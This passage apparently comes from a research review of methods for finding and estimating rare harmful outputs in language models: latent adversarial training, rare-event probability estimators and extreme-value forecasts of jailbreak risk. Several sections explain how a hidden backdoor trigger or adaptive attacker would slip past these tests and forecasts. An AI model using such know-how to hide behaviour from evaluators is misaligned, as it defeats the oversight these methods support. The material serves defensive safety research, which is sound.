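Liu and colleagues tested one latent method on two models, and Casper and colleagues had warned that such methods need careful configuration. Better settings, or more harmless examples in training, might avoid much of the damage. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a version without fixed target replies covers a wider range of harmful behaviour with no loss of usefulness, in tests that included overrefusal. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes the training more efficient by having the defender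 learn small corrections to its activations, and reports that these work best when they are not applied to the very last layers. The most useful next test would compare these newer methods with a training game on the same models, using adaptive attacks and harmless questions that look suspicious.

### Could a real input cause the disturbance?

Latent training may also waste effort on failures that can't happen. Casper and colleagues point out that their attacker creates some internal states that no real input can produce. They see this as an advantage, since it lets the attacker go beyond the inputs people can find.

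*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves a stronger result about steering, a related technique in which researchers push a model's activations in a chosen direction. Steering almost always produces a state that no prompt can reach exactly. A rough count makes this plausible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens. An activation list of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has about $10^{19{,}728}$ possible values. Almost none of those values can come from a 100-token prompt. (The count alone doesn't settle the matter for prompts of several thousand tokens, which are numerous enough to cover them all.)

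This result matters more for inferring real attacks from steering than for training. For training, a state close to the one a jailbreak causes is enough if the rest of the network processes both in the same way. How close disturbed states come to real ones is still unknown, and the paper leaves this question for future work. The distance probably varies by layer and by the size of the disturbance. If most disturbed states are far from real ones, training against them uses up some of the model's capacity and may increase overrefusal without stopping any attack.

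### Probabilities too small to sample

A developer who can't remove a failure would at least like to know how likely it is. Ordinary testing can't measure a probability far below one divided by the number of tests, because the result is nearly always zero failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied ways to do better. Given a model $M$ and inputs $x$ from a known distribution $\mathcal{D}$, they want to estimate

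$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[C(M(x))=1\big]$$

where $C$ is 1 if the output has some unwanted property. They chose a very simple property, that the model's top choice for the next token is one particular token. The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random strings of tokens such as hexadecimal characters or words from Python code. This allowed Wu and Hilton to run each model on about 4.3 billion inputs and measure the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Each estimation method then got a budget of 65,536 runs.

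The first approach is importance sampling. The researcher draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, in which the rare output is common, then corrects for having done so:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

Suppose a word triggers the output and appears in one random input in 10 million. The researcher makes half the sampled inputs contain the word, which is 5 million times too often, so each of these inputs is given a weight of 1/5,000,000, or $2\times10^{-7}$. If 500 of 1,000 samples trigger the output, the estimate is $500\times2\times10^{-7}/1{,}000$, or 1 in 10 million, which matches the true rate.

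This requires finding inputs that trigger the output, so it fails in the same cases as an attacker does. Wu and Hilton's second approach, activation extrapolation, avoids the search. Its main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each of $n$ observed activation lists into two parts, $a^{(i)}$ and $b^{(i)}$, and recombines them in every possible way. If $S$ is the set of activations that produce the target token, the estimate is

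$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\Big|\big\{(i,j): a^{(i)}+b^{(j)}\in S\big\}\Big|$$

Suppose the output requires an unusual value in both parts, and each of these values occurs once in 10,000 inputs. Among 65,536 samples, each value appears six or seven times, but the two almost certainly won't appear together. Recombining the parts gives 4.3 billion pairs, of which about 43 have both unusual values, so the estimate is 1 in 100 million. This estimate is right if the two parts are independent, but if one value prevents the other, the true probability is zero.

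Importance sampling did best in Wu and Hilton's tests, followed by recombination, and both beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton are more interested in methods like recombination, because an estimate can be possible where a search is hopeless. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but treating the codes as random gives a good estimate of the probability of that code, $2^{-256}$.

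A developer could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because importance sampling relies on inputs that trigger the failure. Activation extrapolation doesn't need such inputs, so training against its estimate would be a new kind of safety training.

Hidden triggers are still a much harder case than a hash, because a trigger is a deliberate exception rather than something that behaves like random noise. Wu and Hilton suggest testing for deception with a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input some chance of appearing. For RSA-2048, a distribution of random digits technically qualifies, but it produces the factors less than once in $10^{300}$ tries. An estimator would have to distinguish that probability from zero, and the experiments went no lower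 than $10^{-9}$.

### Newer estimators

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested these methods on the same three small models and got a different ranking. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates to fit the true probabilities before scoring them, partly because their scoring rule couldn't handle an estimate of zero. A developer wouldn't know the true probabilities. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as zero.

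Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. If $s$ measures how close an activation list comes to producing the target token, and $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K$ are increasingly strict thresholds, then

$$\Pr(s\ge L_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

where $L_0$ is low enough for every list to pass. The method keeps the activation lists that pass the first threshold, makes varied copies of them, and tests the copies against the next. If a tenth pass each time, eight rounds reach a probability of 1 in 100 million.

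When overestimates and underestimates were weighted about equally in the scoring, this method beat all the others on two models and tied with recombination on the third. Recombination did better when underestimates were weighted much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer that bias.

The new method generates activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary ones. Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to places where the fit was poor. This would be a serious problem when the failure depends on a hidden trigger, which may cause activations unlike any in the data used for the fit.

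Other work extends estimation to longer outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model would give a harmful answer if asked the same question repeatedly. It steers a copy of the model towards harmful answers, samples from the copy and corrects for the difference, as in importance sampling. According to Parulekar and Liu, this needs far fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. They also describe *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which searches for rare complete answers by making successive changes to sampled text. These methods are closer to what developers need than predicting one token from random strings, but someone still has to supply the question.

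### Forecasting from the most dangerous questions

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) test a model on a small set of questions and forecast how badly it will do on a much larger one. For each question, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is much more informative than a pass, because a question that gets a refusal every time in a small test may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000.

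They convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, suggests that the highest scores often follow a straight line:

$$\log\Pr(\psi_i>\psi)=a\psi+b$$

The slope $a$ is negative, since higher scores are rarer. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of $n$ questions, they find the score that only one question in $n$ should exceed, and convert it back to a probability:

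$$Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad Q_p(n)=e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

As a simplified example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 questions. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. A line through these two points gives $a\approx-5.68$ and $b\approx-19.5$. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions then multiplies the exponent of the highest expected probability by two-thirds, from −6 at 100 questions to −4 at 1,000 and −2.67 at 10,000.

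| Number of questions | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | Forecast |

If the developer had asked each of the 1,000 questions once, the model would almost certainly have passed. The forecast is that 100,000 questions will probably include one that makes the model fail about once in 60 tries.

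Many weak questions can add up to a large risk, so Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure over $n$ questions:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of question $i$.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 questions to predict results for up to 500,000. For comparison, they fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

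| Forecast | Fit to the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst question | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of questions above a chosen danger level | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test questions | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The new method is clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 still corresponds to a factor of 50. Its forecasts for the worst question were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least about 3,000. These large ratios mostly concern very small probabilities. The method underestimated the worst question only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it erred more often on the cautious side.

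Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of the instructions. The average error for the worst question was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. This result is encouraging because the test is closer to the real risk, though it covers one model and 10,000 questions. Sampling so many answers takes a lot of compute, and Jones and colleagues suggested using importance sampling to reduce it. The steered-model method is one way to do that.

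Forecasts could also help direct an attacker's search. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many questions from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Choices based on the forecasts were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. They were correct 79% of the time when the choice made more than a hundredfold difference.

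All these forecasts assume that the test questions and the questions in real use come from the same distribution. In the chemistry tests, the same model generated both sets from the same prompt. Real attackers change their questions when one fails, and Jones and colleagues didn't study this. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses requires a factor of a million.

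A hidden trigger makes the forecast wrong even if the distribution never changes. In the example above, suppose one question in a million contains a trigger that works 95% of the time. A test of 1,000 questions has a 99.9% chance of missing it, which would leave the fitted line unchanged. The developer would then forecast 6.5% for the worst of a million questions, but the true figure will probably be 95%. The line describes how danger increases gradually across ordinary questions, and the trigger doesn't follow that pattern.

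Jones and colleagues suggest also applying the method to live traffic, so that a developer could refit the line as users' queries change. This could give some warning of a jailbreak that people are gradually improving, but not of a trigger that works the first time anyone sends it.
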